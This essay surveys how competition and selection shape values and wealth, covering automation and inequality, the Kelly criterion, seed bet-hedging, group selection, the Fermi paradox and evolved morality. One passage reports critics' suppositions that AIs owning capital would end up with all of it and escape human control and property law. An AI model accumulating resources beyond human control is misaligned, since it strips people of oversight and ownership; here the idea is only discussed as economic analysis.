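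Families have tried to protect their fortunes from their own descendants. Fee tails did this by forcing an estate to pass intact from heir to heir, until most Western countries abolished them one or two centuries ago. Complex family trusts now do something similar. These devices rely on an ancestor's patience instead of the heirs', so the wealth can last even when no descendant has any of the original saver's character.

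Wars and confiscation slow the process if they fall mainly on the rich. With the growth gap from the earlier example, a patient owner who loses half their wealth while the rival loses nothing is set back about 68 years. A disaster that halves both fortunes leaves their shares unchanged. A yearly tax of about 1 per cent on the patient owner's wealth alone would cancel the advantage, which is why redistribution comes up so often in this debate.

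Giving money away reduces an owner's share of wealth just as other spending does. American law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel think this would matter little in an automated economy where returns were many times higher. It would do little to slow a foundation's growth, but the foundation's wealth would still shrink relative to that of a rival that earned the same return and gave nothing away.

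### Capital without workers

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, appeared on 29 December 2025 and was widely debated. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit unless strong redistribution, wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Machines needed workers, so when the rich accumulated more machines, the return on each one fell and wages rose. But once robots and AI can replace all human labour, additional machines no longer need workers, so returns stay high and almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

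Ownership is already far less equal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American incomes before redistribution at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and holdings of listed shares at probably well over 0.9. They expect inequality to keep rising after full automation, because the rich save more and can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. Such companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would stop rising at some very high level.

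Wealth would then end up with people who start out richest, save the most, take roughly the amount of risk that maximises long-run growth, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. This is Becker's result, except that a household that spent its capital would have no wages with which to rebuild it.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise, perhaps to 70 or 80 per cent, but doubts that wages would vanish. For capital's share to approach 100 per cent, either human labour must become worthless or capital must grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if its returns always exceed depreciation plus the return savers demand, however much capital has already accumulated. Rapid progress makes this harder, because each new generation of machines makes the last one obsolete and so raises depreciation.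 If equipment loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return, it must earn 33 per cent a year before anyone adds to it.

Albrecht's argument is a good reason to doubt that workers would end up with nothing, but it is weaker evidence about who would own the capital, because his baseline model gives all savers the same patience. In Becker's model, capital stops growing and workers continue to earn wages, yet the most patient household still owns all the capital. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, a later interview with Trammell, discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming truly self-replicating. Such a measure would help to settle how long returns could stay high.

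Other critics think the essay takes property rights for granted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that its conclusion follows from its premises, but lists several premises that the essay leaves unstated. Humans must stay alive, remain the main owners of capital and make sound decisions among minds far more capable than their own, and others must keep respecting their property however much they own. If AIs could own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, also finds it implausible that such capable AI would remain subject to human control and to the property laws of 2025.

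These objections change who the patient owner is likely to be, but they do not refute selection for patience. An AI that owned property would fit Becker's assumptions better than any family does, because it would have no lifespan to limit its plans and no children to squander its fortune. The objections also show how much the argument depends on force and law, since an owner who saves for 448 years gains nothing if a stronger party then takes the proceeds.

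One commenter on the essay objected that economists usually treat people's preferences as fixed, when culture is always reshaping them. For example, a trust set up to spread a religion might end up with trustees who would rather spend its money on music.

Trammell and Patel themselves describe a case in which saving would stop mattering. If governments permanently capped the gap between the highest income and the median, nobody could keep pulling ahead by accumulating capital. The future might then belong to the people with the most children, and more directly than today, because parents would no longer have to divide a limited inheritance or education budget among their children.

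## When caution outgrows boldness

Trammell and Patel expect wealth to end up with owners who, among other things, take roughly the amount of risk that maximises long-run growth. This can be much less risk than someone eager for growth would choose, because growth compounds and one bad period can undo several good ones.

Suppose a bold type either triples or shrinks to a fifth of its size in each period, with equal chances. If it starts at 100, the four equally likely outcomes after two periods are 900, 60, 60 and 4. Their average is 256, the same as steady growth by a factor of 1.6 would produce, but three of the four are losses. Over a long run, good and bad periods occur about equally often, and each pair of one good and one bad period multiplies the type's size by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Its typical growth factor per period is therefore the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77, which is the geometric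 mean of 3 and 0.2. Long-run growth follows the geometric mean because the logarithm of a lineage's size is a sum of many random steps, and the average step approaches its expected value as the number of periods grows.

A cautious type that grows by a steady factor of 1.1 overtakes almost every bold lineage. After 100 periods it is about 13,800 times its original size. A bold lineage needs at least 63 good periods out of 100 to beat that, and the chance of this is about 0.6 per cent. The average size of bold lineages is still far larger than the cautious type's, but most of that average comes from the fewer than one in 10^16 lineages that have 90 or more good periods.

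### One coin or many

The result reverses if each bold individual faces its own risk. In a population of a million, about half then do well and half do badly in each period, so the total grows by a factor of very nearly 1.6. Starting from 1 per cent of a mixed population, the bold type would outnumber the cautious type after 13 periods.

Selection therefore favours boldness towards independent risks and caution towards shared ones. Hanson could reasonably model his colonists as risk-neutral because their seeds mostly fail independently. The rule applies to behaviour, however. An agent who wants to fill the galaxy has as much reason as anyone to avoid a gamble that could wipe out all its colonies together, so shared risk penalises reckless expansion but not patient, careful expansion.

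### How much to stake

In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out how much a gambler should stake to make wealth grow fastest in the long run. His rule, the Kelly criterion, is to choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For an even-money bet that the gambler wins with probability p, the best stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of current wealth. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, this is 20 per cent, and wealth typically grows by about 2 per cent per bet. A gambler who stakes 40 per cent each time has a higher average return but typically loses money slowly. One who stakes everything has the highest average return but loses it all on the first losing bet.

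The same calculation shows that the cautious type in the first example is too cautious. Suppose an owner splits resources between the bold venture and the safe one, and restores the same split every period. The best share for the bold venture is about 32 per cent, which gives typical growth of 18 per cent per period instead of 10. Competition under shared risk favours a particular amount of boldness, which may be well above zero.

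Blume and Easley connected Kelly's rule to market selection in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). If all investors save the same fraction of their wealth, those who have accurate beliefs and maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth come to dominate the market. Investors with equally accurate beliefs who prefer more or less risk lose ground. In Blume and Easley's 2006 model, attitudes to risk did not determine who survived, because investors also chose how much to save, which could offset the effect of their investments.

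As Brennan and Lo note in *The Origin of Behavior* (2011), the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that Kelly's rule is best only for investors with logarithmic utility. Others may sensibly accept slower growth in exchange for less risk, although their share of wealth will shrink.

### Seeds that wait

In biology, bet-hedging is a strategy that reduces variation in reproductive success but also lowers the average, as *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* defines it. Desert annuals, plants that live for a single season, do this by leaving some seeds dormant in the soil. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* compares these seeds to the safer assets in an investor's portfolio.

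Suppose drought kills every seedling one year in ten, and in other years each seed that germinates leaves five new seeds. Dormant seeds have a 90 per cent chance of lasting another year. If all the seeds germinated at once, their number would grow by an average factor of 4.5 a year, but the first drought would kill them all. Long-run growth is fastest when about 12 per cent stay dormant. This lowers the average factor to about 4.1 but raises the typical long-run factor from zero to 3.1.

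Field evidence fits this picture. Gremer and Venable fitted a model of this kind to observations of desert annuals and found that species whose success after germination varied more from year to year kept a larger proportion of their seeds in the soil. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection* notes that cause and effect could be reversed, because a large seed bank protects a species from bad years and so mutations that make success after germination more variable can spread. Even so, *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* describes bet-hedging in the Sonoran Desert as clearly demonstrated.

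*The Bet-Hedging Strategies for Seedling Emergence of Calligonum mongolicum* describes a shrub in north-western China, where wind can uproot or bury young plants from early spring to summer. About 40 per cent of seedlings emerged in spring and another 7 per cent in late summer or early autumn. Emerging at different times spreads the plant's risk within a year, but these figures do not show that selection produced the pattern.

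### Why mixed behaviour can win

Brennan and Lo's model shows how selection can produce hedging in organisms that cannot plan. Each individual lives for one generation and chooses once between two actions, a and b. In 60 per cent of generations, a yields three offspring and b yields none. In the other 40 per cent, b yields three and a yields none. All individuals in a generation face the same conditions, and offspring inherit their parent's probability of choosing a.

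An individual has the best chance of reproducing if it always chooses a. But a type that always chooses a dies out the first time conditions favour b, so its chance of lasting ten generations is about 0.6 per cent. The type that grows fastest chooses a 60 per cent of the time, which is how often conditions favour a. Its members succeed only 52 per cent of the time, but some survive whichever choice conditions favour. The table compares growth per generation in large populations.

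| Chance of choosing a | Growth factor if everyone faces the same conditions | Growth factor if each individual faces separate conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.80 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| 60% | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.20 |

When conditions are separate, always choosing a is best for both the type and the individual. The best type grows 17.6 per cent more per generation than the best type under shared conditions, and is about 3,325 times as large after 50 generations.

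Exact matching depends on the all-or-nothing payoffs. Brennan and Lo's general condition for mixing is that the average ratio of a's offspring to b's and the average ratio of b's to a's are both at least 1. The bold and cautious options from the first example meet this condition, with ratios of about 1.45 and 2.93. A type whose members each chose the bold option 32 per cent of the time would outgrow both pure types.

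The mixture has to exist within each lineage, which must produce both bold and cautious offspring. If 32 per cent of a population were bold and the rest cautious, but each kind had only offspring like itself, the bold lineages would still dwindle. In the case of values, shared risk could therefore favour families or cultures that keep producing both pioneers and people who prefer to stay at home. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) have since extended the model to AI agents in *Alignment by Socialization*.

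### Attitudes to shared risk

The economist Arthur Robson reached a related conclusion about preferences in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996). He showed that in a changeable environment selection favours types that are less averse to risks individuals face separately than to risks that strike everyone together. In one form of the result, described by Heller and Nehama, growth is fastest when individuals maximise the average number of offspring under independent risk and the average logarithm of offspring number under shared risk. In a 1997 mailing-list post, Hanson suggested that this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse.

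A rare shared disaster can slow growth much more than you would expect from its death toll. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, consider a catastrophe that has a 1 per cent chance of striking each year and kills 97 per cent of the population. It adds about one percentage point to each person's yearly risk of death but lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 points. They cite a genetic study suggesting that the number of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago.

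The theory's predictions depend on how the model represents risk. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, let births and deaths happen continuously and distinguished changes in the environment from natural disasters. If good and bad periods only raise and lower everyone's birth rate, the population grows at the average of the two rates, and sharing the risk does no extra harm. Disasters, by contrast, cut the population all at once. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, found that the difference between shared and independent risk generally returns once birth and death rates depend on age. The difference can also reverse, because shared risk in the fertility of the young sometimes speeds up growth.

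Robson and Robalino think experiments have to settle which model is closer to reality, and describe one by Oprea and Robalino. Each person decided how many of 50 boxes to stack before a laser fired at a random height. They earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. When they played alone, they stacked 19.5 boxes on average, while a risk-neutral person would have stacked 25. They stacked fewer when the same laser also determined the payoffs of 30 other people, even when their choice had no effect on those people. The extra caution disappeared when a player's luck was the opposite of the others'.

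The shift was small, about the size of the usual difference in risk aversion between men and women. The experiment shows that people treat shared risks differently, but they could have learned this from their culture. Robson and Orr (2021) use aversion to shared risks to explain why people invest less in stocks than their attitudes to other risks would predict, since a stock market crash hurts many people at once.

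### Families that inherit their luck

Relatives often share a risk that strangers do not, for instance because they use the same hunting technique or live in the same valley. Heller and Robson (2021), in *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, showed that a population can grow faster when luck is inherited. Suppose nobody dies, and each family has a 10 per cent chance of a 5 per cent yearly birth rate and otherwise has no children. The average birth rate starts at 0.5 per cent. But if children inherit their parents' luck and it rarely changes, lucky families come to make up most of the population, which then grows at nearly 5 per cent a year.

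Selection can therefore favour gambles with a small chance of a large and lasting success. Heller and Robson suggest that this is why people who dislike most risks still buy lottery tickets. Selection can favour some kinds of expansion for the same reason. Most voyages into unknown territory may fail, but one that finds a fertile island can benefit the settlers' descendants for centuries.

But the number of lineages matters. In another of Heller and Robson's examples, each lineage either quadruples or dies out in every period, with equal chances, so lineages double on average. If a million lineages start with one member each, about one will remain after 20 periods. It will have about a trillion members and an even chance of dying out in the next period. With infinitely many lineages, the total population would keep growing, but any finite number of lineages will eventually die out.

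Movement between lineages can prevent this. Heller and Robson simulated 3,000 individuals in 300 lineages whose birth rates switched at random between zero and 2 per cent a year, with a death rate of 1.4 per cent. When individuals rarely changed lineage, a couple of lineages came to hold most of the population, so bad luck in those lineages was enough to make the whole population die out. With enough migration, successful lineages sent members into the others, and the population grew slowly, as the theory predicts for an infinite population. A bold civilisation could also last longer if its lucky colonies resettled people in places that faced different dangers.

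### Self-destruction as a filter

A civilisation with a 2 per cent chance of destroying itself each year has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.98^100), and roughly a 1 in 600 million chance of lasting a thousand years. Growth in the good years cannot make up for self-destruction, which multiplies all earlier growth by zero. Smaller setbacks can also wipe out a small population before its long-run growth rate matters, and *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* finds that survival depends heavily on how much growth varies as well as on its geometric mean.

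Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves before they can settle the galaxy, so self-destruction would filter out aggressive values. In the passage Hanson quotes, they add that restraint must extend "with very high precision, to every state and every individual". This makes sense on a single planet, because one violent faction with powerful enough weapons could kill everyone else.

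An essay on the debate site Cato Unbound objects that Sagan generalised from a warning about humanity to all other species, and had obvious political and moral motives for doing so. His motives do not make him wrong, but his argument depends heavily on the generalisation, because if there are many separate civilisations, a few reckless survivors could still take most of the territory.

Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations, half of them aggressive, and 99 per cent of the aggressive ones destroy themselves. That leaves five aggressive civilisations and 500 peaceful ones. If the five expand twice as fast, each fills eight times the volume of a peaceful one, and together they hold about 7 per cent of the settled space. If they expand ten times as fast, each fills a thousand times the volume, and together they hold about 91 per cent, provided no one stops them. Sagan and Newman weakened their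 own case here because they were willing to assume that advanced civilisations have no population growth and so expand very slowly. But if there had been only ten aggressive civilisations at the start, there would be a 90 per cent chance that none survived.

The risk may continue after expansion begins. Suppose 100 reckless colonies grow at 5 per cent a year, and each has a 2 per cent yearly chance of destroying itself, while 100 cautious colonies grow at 2 per cent in complete safety. After a century only about 13 reckless colonies remain, but they hold 71 per cent of the wealth, because their extra three percentage points of yearly growth more than make up for the 2 per cent yearly losses. If the reckless colonies establish no new ones, however, probably only one or two will be left after another century or so, and eventually none.

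New colonies change this if they are far enough away to escape the disasters at home. If each reckless colony founds another every 25 years on average, new colonies appear about twice as fast as existing ones fail. A line that starts with one colony then has roughly an even chance of lasting indefinitely, and a line that starts with ten has about a 99.9 per cent chance. Self-destruction is therefore much more likely to eliminate reckless civilisations before they leave their planet than after they have settled many stars.

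All this assumes that disasters strike each colony independently. If the reckless colonies all relied on the same technology, and one fault could destroy them all at once, having 100 of them would give no protection. If such a fault had a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, the whole group would have a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century, the same as a single colony, and the cautious would probably end up with everything.

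If one colony's accident could kill everyone, restraint would not protect the cautious. With 100 reckless colonies, each with a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing such an accident, everyone would have only a 13 per cent chance of surviving the first year. Selection could not favour the cautious over their reckless neighbours, because both would die together. It could favour only worlds in which nobody took the risk. Until the accident happened, the reckless would keep gaining ground in their own world, much as the greediest fishing crews do while a shared stock lasts.

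## When competition rewards restraint and cooperation

The greediest crews on a lake catch more fish than their neighbours, but a lake of restrained crews may feed more people than a lake of greedy ones. Restraint can therefore lose ground on every lake and still spread through a region, provided the restrained lakes grow fast enough. In 1970 the American scientist George Price published an equation that separates these two effects. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next as

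Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is each parent's trait value, w is the parent's number of offspring divided by the average number, and Δz is the difference in the trait between the parent and its offspring. The first term, a covariance, is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average of Δz, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

*The Price Equation Program* explains that the "parents" can also be groups. If z is the share of restrained people in each group, the first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures how that share changes within each group. Suppose two villages on separate lakes have 100 people each, and children take after their parents.

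| | First village | Second village | Both villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained people at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Children per restrained person | 2 | 0.8 | |
| Children per greedy person | 2.5 | 1 | |
| Restrained people in the next generation | 160 of 210 (76.2%) | 16 of 96 (16.7%) | 176 of 306 (57.5%) |

In both villages, restrained people have a fifth fewer children than their greedy neighbours, so their share of each village falls. Yet their share of the two villages together rises by 7.5 percentage points, because the first village grows much faster. Selection between the villages adds 11.2 points, and selection within them subtracts 3.7. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes it in a model of bacteria that grow in separate groups and then mix.

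Price's equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it always holds and predicts nothing by itself. Critics whom Gardner cites compare it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner answers that a child learning the game needs to know this. Researchers can use the equation to decide what to measure, but they need evidence about real groups to find out which term is larger.

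### Conditions for restraint to spread

The villages have to differ in their share of restrained people. If each began with 50 restrained and 50 greedy people, the first term would be zero and the restrained share would fall to 44 per cent. They also need to fish separate lakes, because if they shared one, overfishing by the second village would reduce the first village's catch. And people need to stay in their own village, or greedy people would move to wherever the fishing was good.

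Even complete isolation only delays the problem. If birth rates in the first village stayed the same, greedy people would outnumber restrained ones there after seven generations. For restraint to last, new groups have to keep forming with different mixtures of people, which is most likely when each group has few founders. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* reports an experiment with *E. coli* in which some cells sacrifice themselves for their neighbours. These cells persisted only when groups started from about 1.5 cells or fewer on average, so that many groups contained a single type.

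Such groups can also form on their own. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, altruists tended to become rarer within colonies, and selection among colonies had to offset this decline. Many biologists describe the same process as kin selection, in which help goes to relatives who carry the same genes. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* reports that most consider the two descriptions equivalent, although a growing number disagree. Under either description, cooperators must meet each other more often than they would by chance.

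People can create these conditions deliberately. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* argues that rewarding whole groups gives their members a shared fate, and mentions animal breeding as an example. Breeding from the most productive individual hens can reward birds that bully their cage-mates. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead bred from the most productive cages, and the share of hens dying each year fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent within a few generations. Muir decided which cages would breed, and hens could not move between them, a degree of separation that few human groups have.

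### Overuse and evolutionary suicide

Suppose ten crews share a lake where the fish stock grows by 25 per cent each year, and each crew then takes 2 per cent of the fish, so the stock stays constant from year to year. If one crew doubles its share, it catches twice as much as each of the others, and the stock shrinks by only 2.5 per cent a year. If all ten double their shares, the stock shrinks by 25 per cent a year, and less than 6 per cent of it is left after ten years. If one crew then returned to its old share, it would halve its catch, and the stock would still shrink by 22.5 per cent a year.

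Biologists use the term evolutionary suicide for cases in which selection within a population favours a trait that drives the whole population to extinction. When fishing crews share a lake, for example, a shrinking stock does not turn selection against overfishing, because it reduces every crew's catch by the same proportion. Restrained crews benefit from the collapse only if some of them live elsewhere and can resettle the lake.

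Something similar can happen in bacteria. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* describes strains that need a shared substance to survive a lethal stress. Cheaters use the substance without making it, so they spread until there is too little of it and the population collapses. But the collapse can leave groups with very different mixtures of producers and cheaters, and those with more producers survive. Cooperation can therefore recover just after cheaters spread, as long as some groups of producers remain.

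### A virus that killed more slowly

In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, the virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues found that strains which killed between 70 and 95 per cent had become the most common.

Mosquitoes pick up the virus from the skin of living rabbits, so a strain that killed its host in under two weeks had less time to spread than one whose host lived for three or four. Lewontin used this case in his 1970 paper as an example of selection between groups, with the viruses in each rabbit forming one group. The fastest-multiplying viruses become the most numerous within a rabbit, but viruses that keep their host alive and infectious for longer have an advantage in spreading between rabbits.

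The virus did not become harmless, because very mild strains also spread poorly. Rabbits infected with them carried less virus in their skin and recovered sooner. Rabbits meanwhile evolved resistance, and strains collected in the 1990s were again highly lethal to laboratory rabbits that lacked it. Selection favoured the level of virulence that infected the most new hosts, so the virus's "restraint" helped it expand.

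### Fossil evidence from ostracods

If competition within a species can endanger the species, the fossil record might show it. *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods* (Martins, Puckett and colleagues, 2018) covers 93 species of small, shelled crustaceans that lived in what is now Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago. Males in this group have longer shells than females, to make room for a large sperm pump and copulatory organs, so the difference between the sexes indicates how much males invest in reproduction.

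Species with the highest male investment had an estimated extinction rate of 0.64 per million years, compared with 0.06 for those with the lowest. At these rates, the two groups would last an average of 1.6 million and 15.5 million years, respectively. The analysis also considered how widespread each species was and which family it belonged to, but statistical models that linked extinction to the difference between the sexes received 99.3 per cent of the total support. Results from rocks in Alabama were similar.

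In his blog post *For the Good of the Species*, Turchin interprets this as selection at two levels. Each male gains by investing more than his rivals, but species whose males invest too much die out. He compares them to the Irish elk, whose males grew enormous antlers. Martins and colleagues do not make this argument. They think the shells reflect competition between sperm rather than fights between males, and they note that studies of living species disagree about whether sexual selection raises or lowers the risk of extinction.

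A follow-up, *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods* (Martins, Hunt and colleagues, 2020), complicates Turchin's interpretation. It compared species from before and after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Both very high and very low male investment became rarer. Most of the shift away from high investment came from evolution within surviving genera rather than from the loss of whole lineages.

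Selection between species is also very slow. If ostracods breed about once a year, selection among males has more than a million generations to act before an average high-investment species disappears. Competition between species can preserve restraint only if something holds back selection within them. A commenter on Turchin's post suggested that differences between the sexes may be slow to evolve, and Turchin agreed that this could matter a great deal. Competition between civilisations that fail once in thousands of years would have the same problem if greedy people could become more common within a few generations.

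### Growth that uses up its own resources

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) suggests that exponential growth may be impossible to sustain, so civilisations that expand quickly either slow down or collapse. Those that remain could be intelligent and long-lived without having spread far enough for us to notice. This could explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations when the galaxy is old enough for one to have crossed it many times.

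Physics supports part of this argument. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) cites a calculation by Balbi and Lingam that waste heat could make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years if energy use rose by about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, energy use grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand years, so greater efficiency could postpone the limit but not remove it.

Simulations provide less evidence about how often collapse would occur. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, modelled ten possible futures over a thousand years. Civilisations were technologically active for 38 to 100 per cent of the time, and their rate of resource depletion was among the strongest influences on this figure. But Blanco and colleagues chose most of the parameters to fit written scenarios. The two futures they describe as free of collapse had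 no resource depletion and no outside hazards. Their "low-impact" society had the highest depletion rate of the ten, and would exhaust its initial stock of resources in 240 years.

Haqq-Misra and Baum cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari as an intelligent population that did not grow exponentially. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) counters that the !Kung San did not settle the rest of the world, while Western societies expanded over much of it before any collapse could stop them. The paper also notes that when Easter Island's society collapsed, societies on the other Polynesian islands did not. In its rough example of interstellar travel, a solar system could send each neighbour only 50 people every twenty years, too few to spread overcrowding or famine.

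Growth at home is also different from spreading to new places. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that a civilisation could fill the galaxy even if every mature colony's population stayed constant. Each colony would need to launch only one ship every 10,000 years, for any reason. Sustainable colonies would speed this up by lasting long enough to launch many ships. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that slower-growing civilisations could colonise space, and that the limits to exponential growth might lie well beyond a single planet.

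Resource exhaustion therefore selects against civilisations that use up what they have before they can settle elsewhere. It selects much less strongly against the ambition to spread, and the most successful colonists might be people who live frugally at home and keep sending out ships.

### Preferences that partners can see

Restraint can also be an advantage without any group collapsing, if it changes how other people behave. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed studying this with models in which people choose according to their preferences, but their material gains determine how common those preferences become.

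Suppose one person proposes how to divide 100 coins with another, who can accept or reject the offer. If the second person rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cares only about coins will accept a single coin, and a proposer who knows this will offer no more. Someone who resents unfairness enough to reject anything below 40 will get 40, provided the proposer can see this. Being willing to give up money rather than accept an unfair offer can therefore earn a person more, as long as others can see that willingness.

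If proposers cannot see what responders want, each must make the same offer to everyone. Suppose people who reject unfair offers are common enough that 19 proposers in 20 offer 40 coins and the other offers 10. A person who rejects the low offer earns 38 coins on average, and a selfish person who accepts everything earns 38.5. The selfish person gets the high offers because other people reject low ones, and keeps the 10 coins when a low offer comes. In 2001 Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, showed more generally that selfish preferences tend to return when preferences are hidden and people meet at random in large populations.

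Visibility can also reward greed. If a selfish proposer can see that a responder would rather have nothing than accept less than 90 coins, the responder could get 90. Transparent minds might therefore find it easier both to keep promises and to extort. And if selfish people learn to imitate anger at unfairness, proposers can no longer rely on that anger as a sign that someone would reject an unfair offer.

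### Morality when like meets like

Hidden preferences need not be selfish if people tend to meet others like themselves. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull considered people who maximise

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the material payoff to someone who does x while their partner does y, and π(x, x) is their payoff if the partner also does x. The number κ (kappa) is the weight they give to the question "What if everyone did this?" It is 0 for a selfish person and 1 for someone who considers only that question.

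The matching parameter σ (sigma) is the probability that someone of a rare type meets a partner of the same type. It is 0 when people in a large population meet at random, and one-half for siblings when each has an even chance of inheriting a rare trait from one parent. Alger and Weibull proved that, under fairly general conditions, preferences with κ equal to σ resist invasion by any rare type that behaves differently, and that preferences leading to any other behaviour are unstable.

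For example, suppose two partners work on a project. Each unit of effort gives both of them one unit of benefit, and making effort x reduces that person's own payoff by x²/2. Then π(x, y) = x + y − x²/2, and a person with morality κ chooses an effort of 1 + κ. If everyone has a κ of one-half, they each make an effort of 1.5 and earn 1.875. The table shows what a rare newcomer would earn.

| Newcomer's preferences | Newcomer's effort | Payoff if σ = 0 | Payoff if σ = ½ |
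|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (κ = 0) | 1 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Same as everyone else (κ = ½) | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| Fully moral (κ = 1) | 2 | 1.50 | 1.75 |

When partners meet at random, selfish newcomers do best and selfishness spreads. When half of a newcomer's partners share the newcomer's preferences, partly moral people do better than both selfish people, who too often meet each other, and fully moral people, who do too much for partners who do less.

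How moral a population becomes therefore depends on who meets whom. Villages, families and churches raise σ, and anonymous trade with strangers lowers it. The result covers only how people treat their partners. People who ask "What if everyone did this?" when dealing with members of their own group might still cooperate very effectively to take a neighbour's land. War between groups rewards both self-sacrifice for the group and expansion at other groups' expense. In simulations that Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published in 2007, neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could easily evolve alone, but the two could evolve together through such wars.

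### Which valued things are useful enough to survive

Bostrom describes two ways in which competition might remove what people care about even while technology and wealth keep growing. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules. They buy arithmetic from one company, language from another, and eventually a module to make their personal decisions. More efficient rivals displace the uploads who insist on doing their own thinking. The result could be a rich and complex society with nobody conscious in it.

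Bostrom acknowledges that modules might work well together only if each is tailored to the others. Something like a whole human mind could then remain the most efficient unit, but he sees no strong reason to count on this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains that cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of information.

In his other scenario, the workers are conscious but do only repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, friendship and games disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

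One reason for hope is that people and animals already do many things with no obvious practical use. A peacock's tail is good evidence of health because only a healthy bird can bear the burden. Art and play might survive in the same way, as proof of ability that is hard to fake. Bostrom doubts it, because much display in nature serves to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying themselves don't need mates. An auditor might also inspect a mind directly, much as lenders look at bank statements instead of expensive watches. Display is also not always worth having, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth at potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest.

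The point about auditors holds only if minds can be inspected and auditors can be trusted. If neither is possible, displays that use up resources are still useful, but they may not take the form of music rather than waste.

Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful about a world of locusts, the agents who want only to expand. He expects them to keep learning and developing technology, because they would still need to build spaceships and outwit one another. An audience member doubted that locusts would need much intelligence, since the most efficient way to expand might be to start a blight in each new galaxy. Carlsmith agreed that a mindless blight could succeed in some conditions, much as viruses can kill people, but thought that clever rivals and unfamiliar problems would eventually make intelligence necessary.

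Consciousness is harder to predict because nobody knows what it requires. If every mind that can examine itself and model its surroundings is conscious to some degree, competition that rewards those abilities will preserve consciousness too. But in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, a network of modules might have those abilities without being conscious. Corporations and states also keep track of their own affairs and respond to rivals, and people generally assume that they have no experiences beyond those of their members.

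Carlsmith doubts that pleasure would survive as easily. He finds some people's hope that beauty comes with good function less convincing for missiles and factories than for a gazelle. He thinks a locust world might still be varied, with many strategies that keep changing in response to one another. He suggests it might be about as good as nature is now, which some people admire and others find full of suffering.

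More generally, Carlsmith worries that usefulness and value can diverge when competition rewards only one of them. Sweetness, for example, was a good guide to nourishing food until manufacturers learned to sell it without the nourishment. He would not simply let competition run unrestrained, because he finds it plausible enough that the result would be very bad.

### Cooperation with the powerless

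Cooperation is more likely to survive than most things people value because it helps agents compete. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, expects reciprocity among powerful agents to continue and perhaps grow stronger. He is unsure whether compassion for animals and others who can offer nothing in return will last.

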